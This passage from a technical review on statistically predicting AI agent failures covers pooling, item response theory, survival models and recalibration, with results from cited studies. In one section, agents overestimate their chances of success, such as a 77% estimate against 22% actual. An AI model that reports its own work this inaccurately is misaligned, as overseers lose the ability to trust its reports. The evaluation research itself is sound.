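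*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), uses mixed models for a similar purpose. They tested the method on simulated data and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. For accuracy on new questions, the mixed model gave similar estimates to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. This extra precision requires more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check.

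The mixed model also estimates each question's difficulty, which helps evaluators choose predictors for a failure model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, so human difficulty ratings may not predict failure well.

### Estimating results over many runs

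Partial pooling is particularly useful for predicting results over more runs than the data contain. For example, an evaluator with five runs per task might ask how often all of the next 60 runs of a task would succeed. Raising each task's observed success rate to the 60th power gives a badly biased answer, because any task with five successes in five runs gets a probability of 1, although many such tasks would fail at least once in 60 runs.

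In the constructed example, about 47% of tasks would succeed in all of their first five runs, so this calculation would give an average of about 47%. Under Beta(0.3, 0.7), the correct average is about 23%.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested how much pooling reduces this error. They used 104 pairings of a language model with a benchmark, with 80 runs of every task. They fitted a statistical model to a small random subset of the runs and compared its estimates with those from all 80. The model was a mixture of one to four beta distributions, and they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to choose the number. In 95% of the fits that number was one, so an ordinary beta-binomial model was usually enough.

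The next table gives the average error, in percentage points, when the researchers used five runs per task to estimate results over 60 runs. This average covers two measures. The first is the probability that all 60 runs succeed. The second is the probability of at least one success in r runs, averaged over every r from 1 to 60.

| Collection | Tasks per benchmark | Observed rates alone | Beta mixture |
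|---|---|---|---|
| Trace (competition mathematics) | 30 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Math (competition mathematics) | 30–53 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level questions) | 3,600 | 13.7 | 1.4 |

The mixture did best on the collection with 3,600 tasks, which contain much more information about the distribution of success rates than 30 tasks do. The collections also differ in difficulty and in the language models tested, so the number of tasks may not be the only reason. With ten runs per task, the mixture estimated the probability of 60 successes in a row as accurately as the observed rates did with about 30 runs per task.

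Estimates remained very uncertain on the 30 tasks of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. With five runs per task, the 95% intervals averaged 25 to 30 percentage points wide. All 60 intervals, three for each of 20 language models, contained the estimate from 80 runs. The intervals also allow for a different choice of tasks, but the 80 runs used the same 30 tasks, so the test does not show how often the intervals would be right for new ones.

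Direct estimates were more accurate than the mixture when the horizon was no longer than the number of times the evaluator had run each task. For example, if a task succeeded in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three runs contain only successes. That fraction, 0.47, is an unbiased estimate of the probability of three successes in a row, and it requires no assumption about the other tasks. At these horizons, the average error for the probability that every run succeeds was 1.0 points with direct counting and 1.9 with the mixture on Trace, and 0.09 and 0.16 on GPQA. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct counting in these cases and the mixture for longer horizons.

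The mixture also assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's success rate is known. The researchers tested it only on reasoning questions, so its accuracy on long agentic tasks, where runs may share an environment, is uncertain.

### Pooling across systems

When several AI systems have attempted the same tasks, their results can also indicate which tasks are hard. Item response models can use this information. They model the log-odds of success as a system's ability θ minus a task's difficulty β, so the log-odds of failure are β − θ. With only one system, as in the constructed example, −θ acts as the intercept α and each task's β as its random intercept u, so the model is a random-intercept model without predictors.

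When several systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can estimate each task's difficulty from all of their runs. If 20 other systems had already attempted the 60 tasks, the evaluator would know a good deal about the tasks' relative difficulty before running a new system. A few runs of the new system would then help predict its results on all the tasks. This works only to the extent that the same tasks are hard for every system.

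Krsteski and Meyer pool information across systems and across tasks by giving the systems' abilities one normal prior and the tasks' difficulties another, and estimating the width of each from the data. Without these priors, estimates for systems and tasks with few results would be noisy. The priors are centred on zero, which also fixes where zero lies on the scale. The results alone cannot fix this, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged.

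*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) describes a common extension that adds a *discrimination* parameter a for each task, so that the log-odds of success become a × (θ − β). A task with higher discrimination separates strong systems from weak ones more sharply. If θ − β is 1, the probability of success is 0.88 when a is 2 and 0.62 when a is 0.5.

Discrimination also affects how to interpret ability. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of AI capability, notes that two AI models with equal accuracy can have different estimated abilities if their errors occur on questions with different discrimination. Success on a question with a discrimination of 2 counts four times as much toward estimated ability as success on one with 0.5. A ranking by ability may therefore differ from a ranking by failure rate, so an evaluator who wants to predict failures should use the predicted probabilities.

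The method can save many runs once it has data from enough systems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. A post about the research, with the same title, reports that 1–3% of the more than 5,000 questions, or roughly 50 to 150, were enough to predict a model's performance on all of them.

Most evaluations include far fewer systems. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) doubt that standard methods work well with so few. Psychologists developed these methods for tests with many people and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks often have few models and thousands of questions. The abilities of AI models may also cluster instead of following a normal distribution.

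The researchers simulated 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods were sometimes too slow for large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and question-level estimates when there were few AI models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

A task's difficulty is hard to estimate precisely from only a few systems. If each of 20 equally able systems attempts a task once and 80% succeed, the standard error of the task's difficulty is about 0.56 in log-odds. A task whose true success rate is 0.8 could appear to have a rate anywhere from 0.57 to 0.92. With 192 systems, the standard error would be about 0.18. Estimating discrimination as well requires even more data, so leaving it out is safer when there are few systems.

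Missing results can cause further errors. Stanford AIMS Lab writes in its textbook on AI measurement that standard item response models suit complete tables of results, while tables with systematic gaps need models that account for why results are missing. For example, an evaluator might stop testing a system on expensive tasks after a few early failures. The missing results would then be mostly failures, and an analysis that ignored this could overestimate the system's ability.

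When no system has attempted a task, the predictors matter more than the fitting method. Krsteski and Meyer tried other ways of fitting the model, but their predictions were still worse for new benchmarks than for familiar ones.

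## Predicting the step at which a run fails

The models so far give one failure probability for the whole run. An evaluator may also want to know when a failure is likely, for example to decide how many steps a system should take before a person checks its work. Suppose that a run in the constructed example lasts up to 20 steps, each a single action by the system. The run fails as soon as the system breaks a rule, for example by deleting a file it had to keep, and succeeds if the system completes step 20 without breaking one.

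Two systems that both fail in 30% of their 20-step runs can need very different supervision. If one system fails only in the first five steps, a run that gets past step 5 is safe, but if the other fails only in the last five, a run that has gone well for 15 steps still has a 30% risk of failing.

### Hazard, survival and censoring

Medical researchers use *survival analysis* to study the time until an event such as death or relapse. The *hazard* at step t, written h(t), is the probability that a run fails at that step if it has not failed earlier. *Survival*, S(t), is the probability that it gets through the first t steps without failing:

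S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

If the hazard is the same at every step, a 0.7 probability of surviving 20 steps means a hazard of 1 − 0.7^(1/20), or about 0.018 per step.

A run is *censored* if observation ends before it fails. Suppose the evaluator stops half of the 600 runs after step 10 to save money. If the hazard is constant, about 90 of the 300 full-length runs and about 49 of the 300 shortened runs fail. The true failure rate is 30%, but counting the other 251 shortened runs as successes gives 23%, and leaving them out gives 40%. Survival analysis uses those 251 runs as evidence about steps 1 to 10 only, which gives the right answer on average if the decision to stop a run is unrelated to its risk of failing. An evaluator who stops the runs that seem to be going badly will underestimate the hazard at later steps.

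Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, model the hazard with logistic regression:

log-odds of h(t) = αₜ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each step has its own intercept αₜ, and the data have one row for each step of each run. A run that fails at step 7 has seven rows, with the outcome 0 in the first six and 1 in the last. A run that never fails has only zeros. Multiplying the probabilities of the seven rows gives [1 − h(1)] × … × [1 − h(6)] × h(7), which is the probability of failing at step 7. Ordinary logistic regression software can therefore fit the model. Predictors, such as the number of error messages so far, can change from row to row.

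### Counting failures instead of rows

With 20 steps per run, the 600 runs produce up to 12,000 rows. Failed runs stop early, so there would be about 10,200 if the hazard were constant. The dataset has many more rows than before, but still only 180 failures on 60 tasks.

The sample-size formula for success-or-failure outcomes required 439 independent runs for eight parameters, assuming an R² of 0.15. An evaluator who enters the same R² but counts rows instead of runs would conclude that 439 rows, or about 26 runs, are enough. That R² is too high for rows, because the predictors explain no more than before but their contribution is spread over 17 times as many rows as runs. The R² per row is only about 0.0095, and with this value the formula requires about 7,500 rows, or 443 runs, which is almost the same as before. The existing 60 tasks therefore still support only about two parameters.

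Recording the exact step of each failure reduces the variance of a predictor's estimated effect by only about 1% if the hazard is constant and the predictor multiplies it by the same factor at every step. If 90% of runs failed, the reduction would be about 35%, because a record of only success or failure would then barely distinguish between runs.

Medical sample-size calculations for survival models also count people and events. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a six-parameter model that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years. At an expected R² of 0.14, the model needs at least 355 participants, who would have about 126 recurrences in 1,268 person-years. Splitting those person-years into monthly rows would create about 15,200 rows but add no recurrences.

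### How many parameters the timing needs

The curve of the hazard over time also uses parameters, in addition to those of the predictors.

| Hazard over 20 steps | Parameters for the curve | Failures per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 180 |
| Weibull | 2 | 90 |
| Free at each step | 20 | 9 |

The *Weibull* curve has a scale λ and a shape k. Its survival function is S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k), and its hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1). The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1 and rises when k is above 1. In each row below, 180 of the 600 runs fail by step 20.

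| Shape k | Failures by step 5 | Failures by step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98 | 134 |
| 1 | 51 | 98 |
| 2 | 13 | 51 |

A free hazard can follow any pattern, but with about nine failures per step the estimates are imprecise. Even if all runs were independent, an estimated hazard of 1.8% would have a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 3.4%. If no run failed at step 14, that step's intercept would have no finite estimate, which is the separation problem again. With 60 tasks, an evaluator could instead use a Weibull curve, or give each block of five steps its own hazard, which takes four parameters.

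A constant hazard may be good enough for planning a study. Riley and colleagues use one because a Weibull model has an extra parameter whose uncertainty complicates the calculation. In two clinical datasets, the constant-hazard model gave uncertainty intervals for individual risks that were close to those from Weibull and more flexible models.

Differences between tasks can distort the hazard curve. Suppose half of the tasks have a 5% failure rate, the other half have a 55% failure rate, and the hazard on each task is constant. The average hazard is 2.1% at step 1. By step 20 it is 1.5%, because many runs of the hard tasks have already failed and most of the remaining runs are of easy tasks. An evaluator who ignored the differences between tasks could wrongly conclude that the system becomes more reliable as a run continues. Including a random intercept for each task helps to separate these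 differences from a real fall in hazard, though only roughly with 60 tasks.

### Two studies of long interactions

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long language models keep to a correct answer under pressure. They asked nine models 700 questions, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and challenged that answer up to eight times with prompts such as "Are you sure?". They predicted when the first wrong answer would occur, using data from 36,951 turns. The main predictors measured *drift*, the change in meaning from one prompt to the next or over the conversation so far.

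They compared several survival models using the C-index, the share of comparable pairs of conversations in which the one that fails first has the higher predicted risk. A Weibull model reached 0.874, a Cox model (which assumes no particular shape for the baseline hazard) 0.861 and a random survival forest 0.845. However, they held out 20% of conversations rather than whole questions. Since all nine AI models received the same questions, nearly every question in the test set probably also appeared in the training data with another AI model. The C-index is therefore weak evidence of how well the survival models would predict failure on new questions.

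Their calibration results are harder to interpret. The Brier score, averaged over the eight turns, was 0.180 for the Weibull model and 0.344 for the Cox model. Lower is better, and the Cox model did worse than predicting a 50% risk for every conversation, which would score 0.25. At turn 8, one of the other models had a Brier score of 0.000, which would require almost perfect predictions of which conversations survive. The calculation may have treated every conversation as having failed by then.

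Li and colleagues found that a sudden change of meaning sharply raised the hazard of failure, while greater accumulated drift was associated with longer survival, which they interpret as adaptation. But accumulated drift can only grow as a conversation continues, and their Weibull model uses summaries of whole conversations. If those summaries stop at the failure, the drift total depends on how long the conversation lasted. Their Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same turn, and greater drift was still associated with a lower hazard. Even so, the surviving conversations may be about questions that are easier for the AI system.

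Bogdanov and colleagues collected far more runs, 84,540 from eight language models, but all of a single task. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run and counted as failure, or wait for a larger one. They varied the agent's assigned character, whether it saw what other agents did, and whether it had to question itself before acting. The runs included 14,025 failures, or about 700 per step, which was enough to estimate a separate hazard for each step. Telling the agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of failure at a given step by 8.65, while requiring it to question itself multiplied them by 1.10.

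The regression gives every language model the same curve, shifted up or down. But some models had a nearly flat hazard, some failed mostly at the start, and some had both an early and a late peak. Fitting each model its own curve, with no constraint on its shape, would take 160 parameters, and for GPT-4o-mini the researchers could classify only 15 failures, fewer than the number of steps. The study estimates the effects of the experimental conditions. It had only one task, so it could not hold out others to test predictions on.

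### Right, wrong or unfinished

Many runs end when the system submits an answer, so at each step a run may finish correctly, finish wrongly or continue. Statisticians call the two ways of finishing *competing risks*, because a run that finishes correctly can no longer finish wrongly. Each has its own hazard, which is the probability that a run finishes that way at a given step if it is still running just before it. The probability that a run finishes wrongly at a given step is the probability that it is still running just before that step times the hazard of a wrong finish at that step. Adding these products for all steps up to t gives the probability that the run has finished wrongly by step t.

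If 8% of the remaining runs finish correctly at each step and 2% finish wrongly, then after 20 steps about 70% are right, 18% wrong and 12% unfinished. Treating correct finishes as ordinary censoring would put the share of wrong finishes at 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, because it assumes those runs could still go wrong later. If the limit were 40 steps, 79% would be right, 20% wrong and 1% unfinished, a change that a model of overall failure could not predict.

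Separate hazards are hard to estimate from a small dataset. With eight predictors, they require 16 coefficients instead of eight, and only about 105 of the failures in this example are wrong finishes, equivalent to about 19 independent ones if the usual design effect applies.

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, had enough data for such a model. They had ten language models answer each of 2,787 mathematics questions ten times, for a total of 278,700 answers. They measured time in tokens generated, with a limit of 4,096, and censored answers that reached the limit. Two of the language models had similar failure rates for very different reasons. Of 13,870 answers each, Qwen3 14B gave 1,625 wrong ones and left 130 unfinished, while Qwen3.5 9B gave 285 wrong ones and left 1,350 unfinished. A higher limit could therefore help Qwen3.5 9B much more than Qwen3 14B.

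Jiang and colleagues fitted the survival model on 1,400 questions and tested it on the other 1,387. The average Brier score over all token limits was 0.0910 for the full model, 0.0939 with constant hazards, 0.0973 without question features, and 0.0996 with constant hazards and no question features. The full model had up to 400 coefficients for its hazard curves alone, and a penalty kept neighbouring parts of each curve similar.

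Whether those extra coefficients help depends on what is being predicted. The researchers also estimated how often at least one of ten answers would be correct. With a limit of 256 tokens, the observed share was 0.105. After recalibration, the full model predicted 0.103 and the constant-hazard model predicted 0.219. With the full 4,096 tokens, the observed share was 0.958, and the constant-hazard model was slightly closer, at 0.952 compared with the full model's 0.939. An evaluator who only needs the final result may therefore have little use for a detailed curve.

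The study also shows how validation data can leak into features even when the final test is sound. The researchers reduced each question's 4,096-number text representation to ten features that separate subjects and difficulty levels. They derived these features from all 1,400 training questions, including those they later used for internal validation. The validation score was 0.073, much better than the 0.091 on new questions. The new questions were somewhat harder, but judging by the model with no question features, the difference in difficulty accounts for only about a third of the gap.

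### Predictions that change during a run

A survival model can update its prediction as a run proceeds. If a run has passed step t, its risk of failing by step 20 is

1 − S(20)/S(t)

In the constructed example, this risk starts at 30%. After ten steps without failure, it is 16% with a constant hazard, 10% with a Weibull shape of 0.5 and 23% with a shape of 2. The risk falls partly because fewer steps remain.

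Li and colleagues applied the same formula to only the next two turns to raise alerts during conversations. In a test on 140 conversations, 88 of which failed, the monitor raised an alert before 76% of the failures, typically two turns ahead, and in 19% of the conversations that did not fail. A rule based on drift alone caught 62% of failures and raised false alerts in 32% of the other conversations. If only 2% of conversations failed, and the monitor's detection and false-alert rates stayed the same, only about one in 13 conversations with an alert would go on to fail.

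Predictions updated during a run can look better than they are because failed and successful runs often differ in length. Suppose one run succeeds after 10 steps and another fails when it reaches a limit of 30 steps. If each step is labeled with its run's outcome, and the predicted score for success depends only on the step number and falls with each step, the AUROC across all pairs of successful and failed steps is 0.83. Yet both runs have the same score at any step they both reach, so the score can't show which one to stop.

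*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) measured this effect. An agent built on a small language model stated at every step its confidence that the run would succeed, and Hathidara trained it to make this confidence match the outcomes. On 128 household tasks in the text simulation ALFWorld, the untrained agent's confidence had an AUROC of 0.740 over all steps, while the step number alone had 0.817. The confidence of the four trained versions did not beat the step number on their own runs either. In the first three steps, where runs hardly differ in length, the step number was no better than chance (0.499), but training raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790.

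Most of that gain seems to come from recognising hard tasks. When Hathidara compared successful and failed runs of the same task over the same three steps, the AUROC did not clearly improve, going from 0.606 before training to between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards. These estimates are uncertain because at most 20 tasks had both successes and failures. In TextWorld, a set of text games, results within tasks did improve in the early steps, but a control experiment left it unclear whether the confidence training was the cause.

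The improvement in calibration was also smaller than it looked. Over all steps on ALFWorld, the Brier score fell from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054. But only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful runs, since failed runs were about four times as long. Predicting a 5.7% chance of success at every step would therefore score 0.054.

To test whether a model distinguishes good runs from bad ones, an evaluator should therefore compare runs of the same task at the same step. In the constructed example, the runs of about 27 of the 60 tasks would all succeed or all fail, which leaves about 33 tasks for this comparison.

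## How complex a failure model can usefully be

Adding a predictor, a random slope or a separate hazard for each step lets a failure model describe an AI system in more detail, but also lets it fit more noise. To decide how much detail 60 tasks can support, an evaluator needs a measure of complexity that works equally well for a logistic regression, a random forest and a fine-tuned language model.

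### Effective degrees of freedom

The number of coefficients is a poor measure. Eight coefficients that a strong prior holds near zero can fit much less noise than eight unrestricted ones, and a random forest has no coefficients to count. *Effective degrees of freedom* instead measure how closely a model's predictions follow the outcomes in its fitting data:

df = sum over all runs of cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ)/var(yᵢ)

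Here yᵢ is the outcome of run i and ŷᵢ is the model's fitted probability of failure for that run. The covariance describes how the two would vary together if the evaluator repeated the same runs of the same tasks many times and refitted the model each time.

A model that predicts the overall failure rate for all 600 runs has one degree of freedom, because each outcome has a weight of 1/600 in its own prediction. A table with a separate failure rate for each task has 60, because each outcome has a weight of 1/10. Ordinary logistic regression with an intercept and eight coefficients has nine.

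With shrinkage, each coefficient uses less than one degree of freedom. In the constructed example, a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 multiplies each ordinary estimate by about 0.85, so eight uncorrelated coefficients use 6.8 degrees of freedom. With a standard deviation of 0.1, they use 1.5. Even 40 roughly uncorrelated predictors use only about 2.2 if the standard deviation is 0.05. For a horseshoe prior, the sum of these multipliers is the effective number of non-zero coefficients.

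Searching for predictors also uses degrees of freedom, even if most of the candidates don't end up in the model. Suppose the evaluator tries eight uncorrelated predictors that have nothing to do with failure and keeps the one with the strongest association. The final model has one predictor, but the search and the fit together use about 3.5 degrees of freedom, which is the average of the largest of eight squared standard normal draws. The sample-size formula counts all eight candidates, which is cautious.

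A decision tree that keeps splitting until every task has its own branch has 60 degrees of freedom, the same as the table. Averaging many trees reduces this number by an amount that depends on the settings. For such methods, the evaluator can estimate the number by simulating new outcomes from a fitted model, refitting, and measuring how strongly each prediction moves with its own outcome across a few hundred repetitions.

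A high number of degrees of freedom isn't always a fault. Partial pooling uses about 55 on the 60 tasks, which helps predict further runs of those tasks but not runs of new ones. For new tasks, the relevant degrees of freedom are those used to fit relations that the model will apply to them.

### Missing structure and fitting noise

A failure model's error on new tasks has three sources: random variation that no model could predict, real structure that the model leaves out, and noise in the data used to fit it. Adding complexity reduces the error from omitted structure but increases the error from noise in the fitting data.

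In the constructed example, suppose that the eight coefficients, at their best possible values, would lower the log loss on new tasks from 0.611 to 0.530, a gain of 0.081. Having to estimate them offsets part of that gain, because each coefficient adds roughly 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, where n is the effective sample size. With 109 effective runs, that is 0.0046 per coefficient and 0.037 for all eight, which leaves a gain of about 0.044.

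If two of the predictors account for 80% of the possible gain, a model with only those two gains 0.065 and loses 0.009, for a net gain of 0.056. The smaller model predicts better if its two predictors account for at least 66% of the possible gain. With 600 different tasks, each run once, that threshold would be 94%, so the larger model would usually predict better.

Each degree of freedom reduces the gain by 0.0046, so about 18 would cancel the whole gain of 0.081. A more flexible model can still do better if it captures structure that the eight coefficients cannot express, but the improvement has to outweigh the extra noise. The formula assumes few parameters relative to the data, so it probably understates the loss for very flexible models.

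The main options, from least to most demanding, are:

| Failure model | What the 60 tasks have to determine | Effective degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| One failure rate | An average | 1 |
| An existing score, recalibrated | An intercept and a slope | 2 |
| Two predictors chosen in advance | An intercept and two coefficients | 3 |
| Eight predictors, prior standard deviation 0.5 | An intercept and eight shrunken coefficients | About 8 |
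| Random forest or fine-tuned language model | The form of the relation itself | Up to 60 |

Recalibration ranks low because the table counts only what the evaluator estimates from the 60 tasks. The existing score may come from an extremely complex model, but that model cannot have fit the noise in these tasks' outcomes if it has never used them.

### Recalibrating an agent's own estimate

To recalibrate a score, the evaluator fits the same equation that defines the calibration slope, but uses it to correct the predictions rather than to assess them. Machine-learning researchers call this method *Platt scaling*. The intercept corrects scores that are too high or too low overall, and the slope corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious.

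One score that is easy to collect is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on three language models to estimate the probability of success on 100 coding tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They collected estimates before, during and after the work, always from the same language model that did the task. All three models were overconfident. Gemini 3 Pro was the most overconfident after the work, with an average estimate of 77% and an actual success rate of 22%.

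Recalibration would greatly improve these estimates, but it wouldn't make them useful for choosing between tasks. Gemini's estimates after the work had an AUROC of 0.51, so the best recalibration slope is close to zero and nearly every recalibrated estimate would be about 22%. The Brier score would fall from 0.65 to about 0.17, the same as from predicting 22% for every task.

GPT-5.2 Codex predicted a 73% success rate and succeeded on 35% of tasks. Platt scaling reduced its calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed success rates, from 0.42 to 0.01. However, a constant prediction of 35% would also have an error near zero. With an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated estimates would mostly lie between about 29% and 42%. Kaddour and colleagues don't mention fitting the scaling on separate tasks, and a two-parameter fit will nearly always look well calibrated on its own data.

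Only the estimates made before the work can serve as predictions for a run that hasn't started. Their AUROCs were 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini, slightly higher than for the estimates made after the work. But the 95% intervals for GPT and Claude ran from about 0.5 to above 0.75, so 100 tasks were too few to show clearly that the estimates beat chance. Gemini's estimates before starting averaged 99%, so they hardly differed between tasks.

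An evaluator who uses estimates made during a run needs a separate correction for each checkpoint. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% after a quarter of the steps, 37% after half and 17% after three quarters, while its actual success rate was 27%. A correction fitted at the first checkpoint would make the last estimate much too pessimistic. The drop in confidence was also of little use for predicting the outcome, since it was similar in successful and failed runs.

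Asking a better question can add information that recalibration can't. Kaddour and colleagues told some agents to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating its chance of success. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad solutions, so recalibration with two fitted parameters could have had the same effect. Claude's estimates fell more for bad solutions, and its AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though that increase could be due to chance.

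Even two parameters need a fair amount of data. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients whose true risks were known and measured the average distance between predicted and true risk. In one typical scenario, with a model developed on 500 patients and an event rate of 10%, recalibrating on another 100 patients raised this distance from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibrating on 500 patients left it about the same or slightly lower. Recalibration produced large gains only where the original predictions were poor.

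However, models were poorly calibrated when applied to a population with a very different event rate. In data from a stroke trial, the rate was 80% in one population and 55% in the other, and the estimated calibration error was 20 to 22 percentage points. Recalibrating the models on 500 local patients reduced the error to about 2 points, while using 100 patients helped less.

The constructed example has 109 effective runs, but at a failure rate of 0.3 they contain more events than 100 of Ebrahim's simulated patients. The evaluator in this example should recalibrate a score that is off by tens of percentage points, as the agents' estimates were, but it is better to leave an already close score alone or correct it with an intercept only.

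### What a few labelled tasks add

Stanford's AIMS laboratory is running *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, a public test of how much a program can predict from few results. Each program receives descriptions of an AI system and a benchmark question, and returns the probability that the system will answer correctly. The questions come from benchmarks that the organisers kept out of the public training data.

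For each pairing of a system and a benchmark, the program makes its predictions after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 results. These come from one half of the questions, the scored predictions concern the other half, and all repeated answers to a question stay on the same side. The final measure combines the six Brier scores:

Brier ALC = 0.1 × B₀ + 0.2 × (B₁ + B₃ + B₇ + B₁₅) + 0.1 × B₃₁

ALC is the area under the learning curve, and B₇ is the Brier score with seven results. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Teams can submit programs until 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*, so scores reported before then are provisional.

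One entry shows how far a very simple model can get. Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, ignored the text of the questions and predicted the same probability for every question in a benchmark:

probability of success = (2m + s)/(2 + n)

Here s is the number of successes among the n results seen so far, and m is a starting estimate that counts as much as two results. This is the beta-binomial update again. The team calculated m from 17.7 million public responses. They used the same language model's average success on other benchmarks if there was enough data, and an average over all language models otherwise.

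In the team's single online test, the entry scored 0.188. On 79 public pairings of systems and benchmarks, which the team used for closer analysis, it scored 0.2003. Replacing the fitted m with 0.5 for every system gave 0.1996, so the millions of earlier responses didn't improve the average result. With no results from the new benchmark, the fitted version had a Brier score of 0.253, slightly worse than always predicting 0.5.

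This result supports only limited conclusions. In 46 of the 79 pairings, the program fell back on the overall average, which is close to 0.5 anyway. That average also mixes very different benchmarks, including some where "success" means that an attack on the system worked. A starting estimate from similar benchmarks might do better. But the experiment does show the danger of trusting a poor estimate. When Ergun and colleagues gave m the weight of 32 results instead of two, the score worsened to 0.229.

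Results from the benchmark itself helped far more. The Brier score fell from 0.253 with no results to 0.200 with three, 0.178 with 15 and 0.174 with 31. After that, estimating the success rate more precisely would lower the score by perhaps another 0.005. Any larger improvement would require distinguishing easy questions from hard ones, and a program can learn little about that from 31 results from one system. The team also tuned its method on these 79 pairings, so the scores may be somewhat better than it would achieve on new ones.

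### Learning from other systems' results

Other systems' results can supply what the target system's few runs cannot, a large sample of tasks with known outcomes. An *assessor* is a model that predicts whether an AI system will succeed on a single question. Normally it needs thousands of results from that system. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to avoid this by training one assessor on many language models at once:

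1. They collected the results of earlier language models on a large set of questions.
2. They chose a small reference set from these questions.
3. They trained the assessor to predict success on any question from features of its text and from the language model's successes and failures on the reference set.
4. To predict a new language model's results, they ran it on the reference set only.

On new questions of familiar kinds, an assessor given the new language model's results on only the reference questions was about as accurate as one trained on its results on the full set. Choosing the reference questions at random worked as well as the more elaborate methods tested. On new kinds of question, all the assessors became less accurate and none was clearly best. The language models in the study date from early 2024 or before, but more recent work has found the same pattern.

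Borrowing from other systems also helps less as the target system's own results accumulate. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) predicted a language model's overall score on a benchmark from its similarity to other language models, judged from the text of stored answers. The table gives the average absolute error on two collections, one with 93 language models and 18 benchmark tasks and the other with 45 models and 16 tasks.

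| Method | 93 models, 1 question | 93 models, 8 questions | 45 models, 1 question | 45 models, 8 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own results only | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.081 |
| Borrowing from other models | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| Ensemble | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

With one question per task, borrowing results from other systems more than halved the error in the estimated average score on both collections. With eight questions, the model's own results gave a more accurate estimate than borrowing did on the larger collection, though an ensemble of methods did better than either. An evaluator with ten runs of each of 60 tasks would therefore have little need for other systems' results to estimate that average. A bank of such results is more promising for learning which features make a task hard.

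### Transfer to new kinds of task

A relation learned from a bank is useful only if it holds for the evaluator's tasks, and flexible models often learn relations that don't. Zhou and colleagues trained three types of assessor separately for each of 15 language models, using 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The first two types were random forests. One used 19 numbers for each question, mostly a language model's ratings of how much the question requires abilities such as logical reasoning or knowledge of various fields. The other used an average of numerical representations of the question's words. The third type was a language model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

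The table gives the average AUROC, with the calibration error in brackets.

| Assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings, random forest | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Word representations, random forest | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

The methods differed little on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the forest with word representations was no better than chance, probably because it had relied on words that identified the benchmark. The forest with demand ratings did much better with the same algorithm, so the choice of predictors mattered more than the flexibility of the method. The fine-tuned language model took 300 hours on one graphics processor for each language model it assessed, compared with four seconds for the forest with demand ratings.

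That forest was still trained on thousands of results from the system it was predicting. An evaluator with 60 tasks could not add all 19 of its ratings as new predictors, because 60 tasks are enough to fit only about two. Zhou and colleagues report that the six most important ratings predicted almost as well as all 19, so an evaluator may be able to use their results to choose one or two in advance. On new benchmarks, the AUROC fell more for some systems than for others, from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model.

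Krsteski and Meyer compare simple and flexible methods more directly on agentic tasks. They predicted the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from 217 features, without using any runs of those tasks. The features included the length of the task description, numerical representations of text, and *entropy*, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about each next word as it reads a chain of reasoning about the task. The actual difficulties came from the results of 497 combinations of language model and scaffold. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. These correlations come from a separate analysis, whose ridge figures are somewhat higher than those quoted at the beginning.

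| Method | Familiar benchmarks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.451 | 0.295 |
| Ridge regression | 0.454 | 0.277 |
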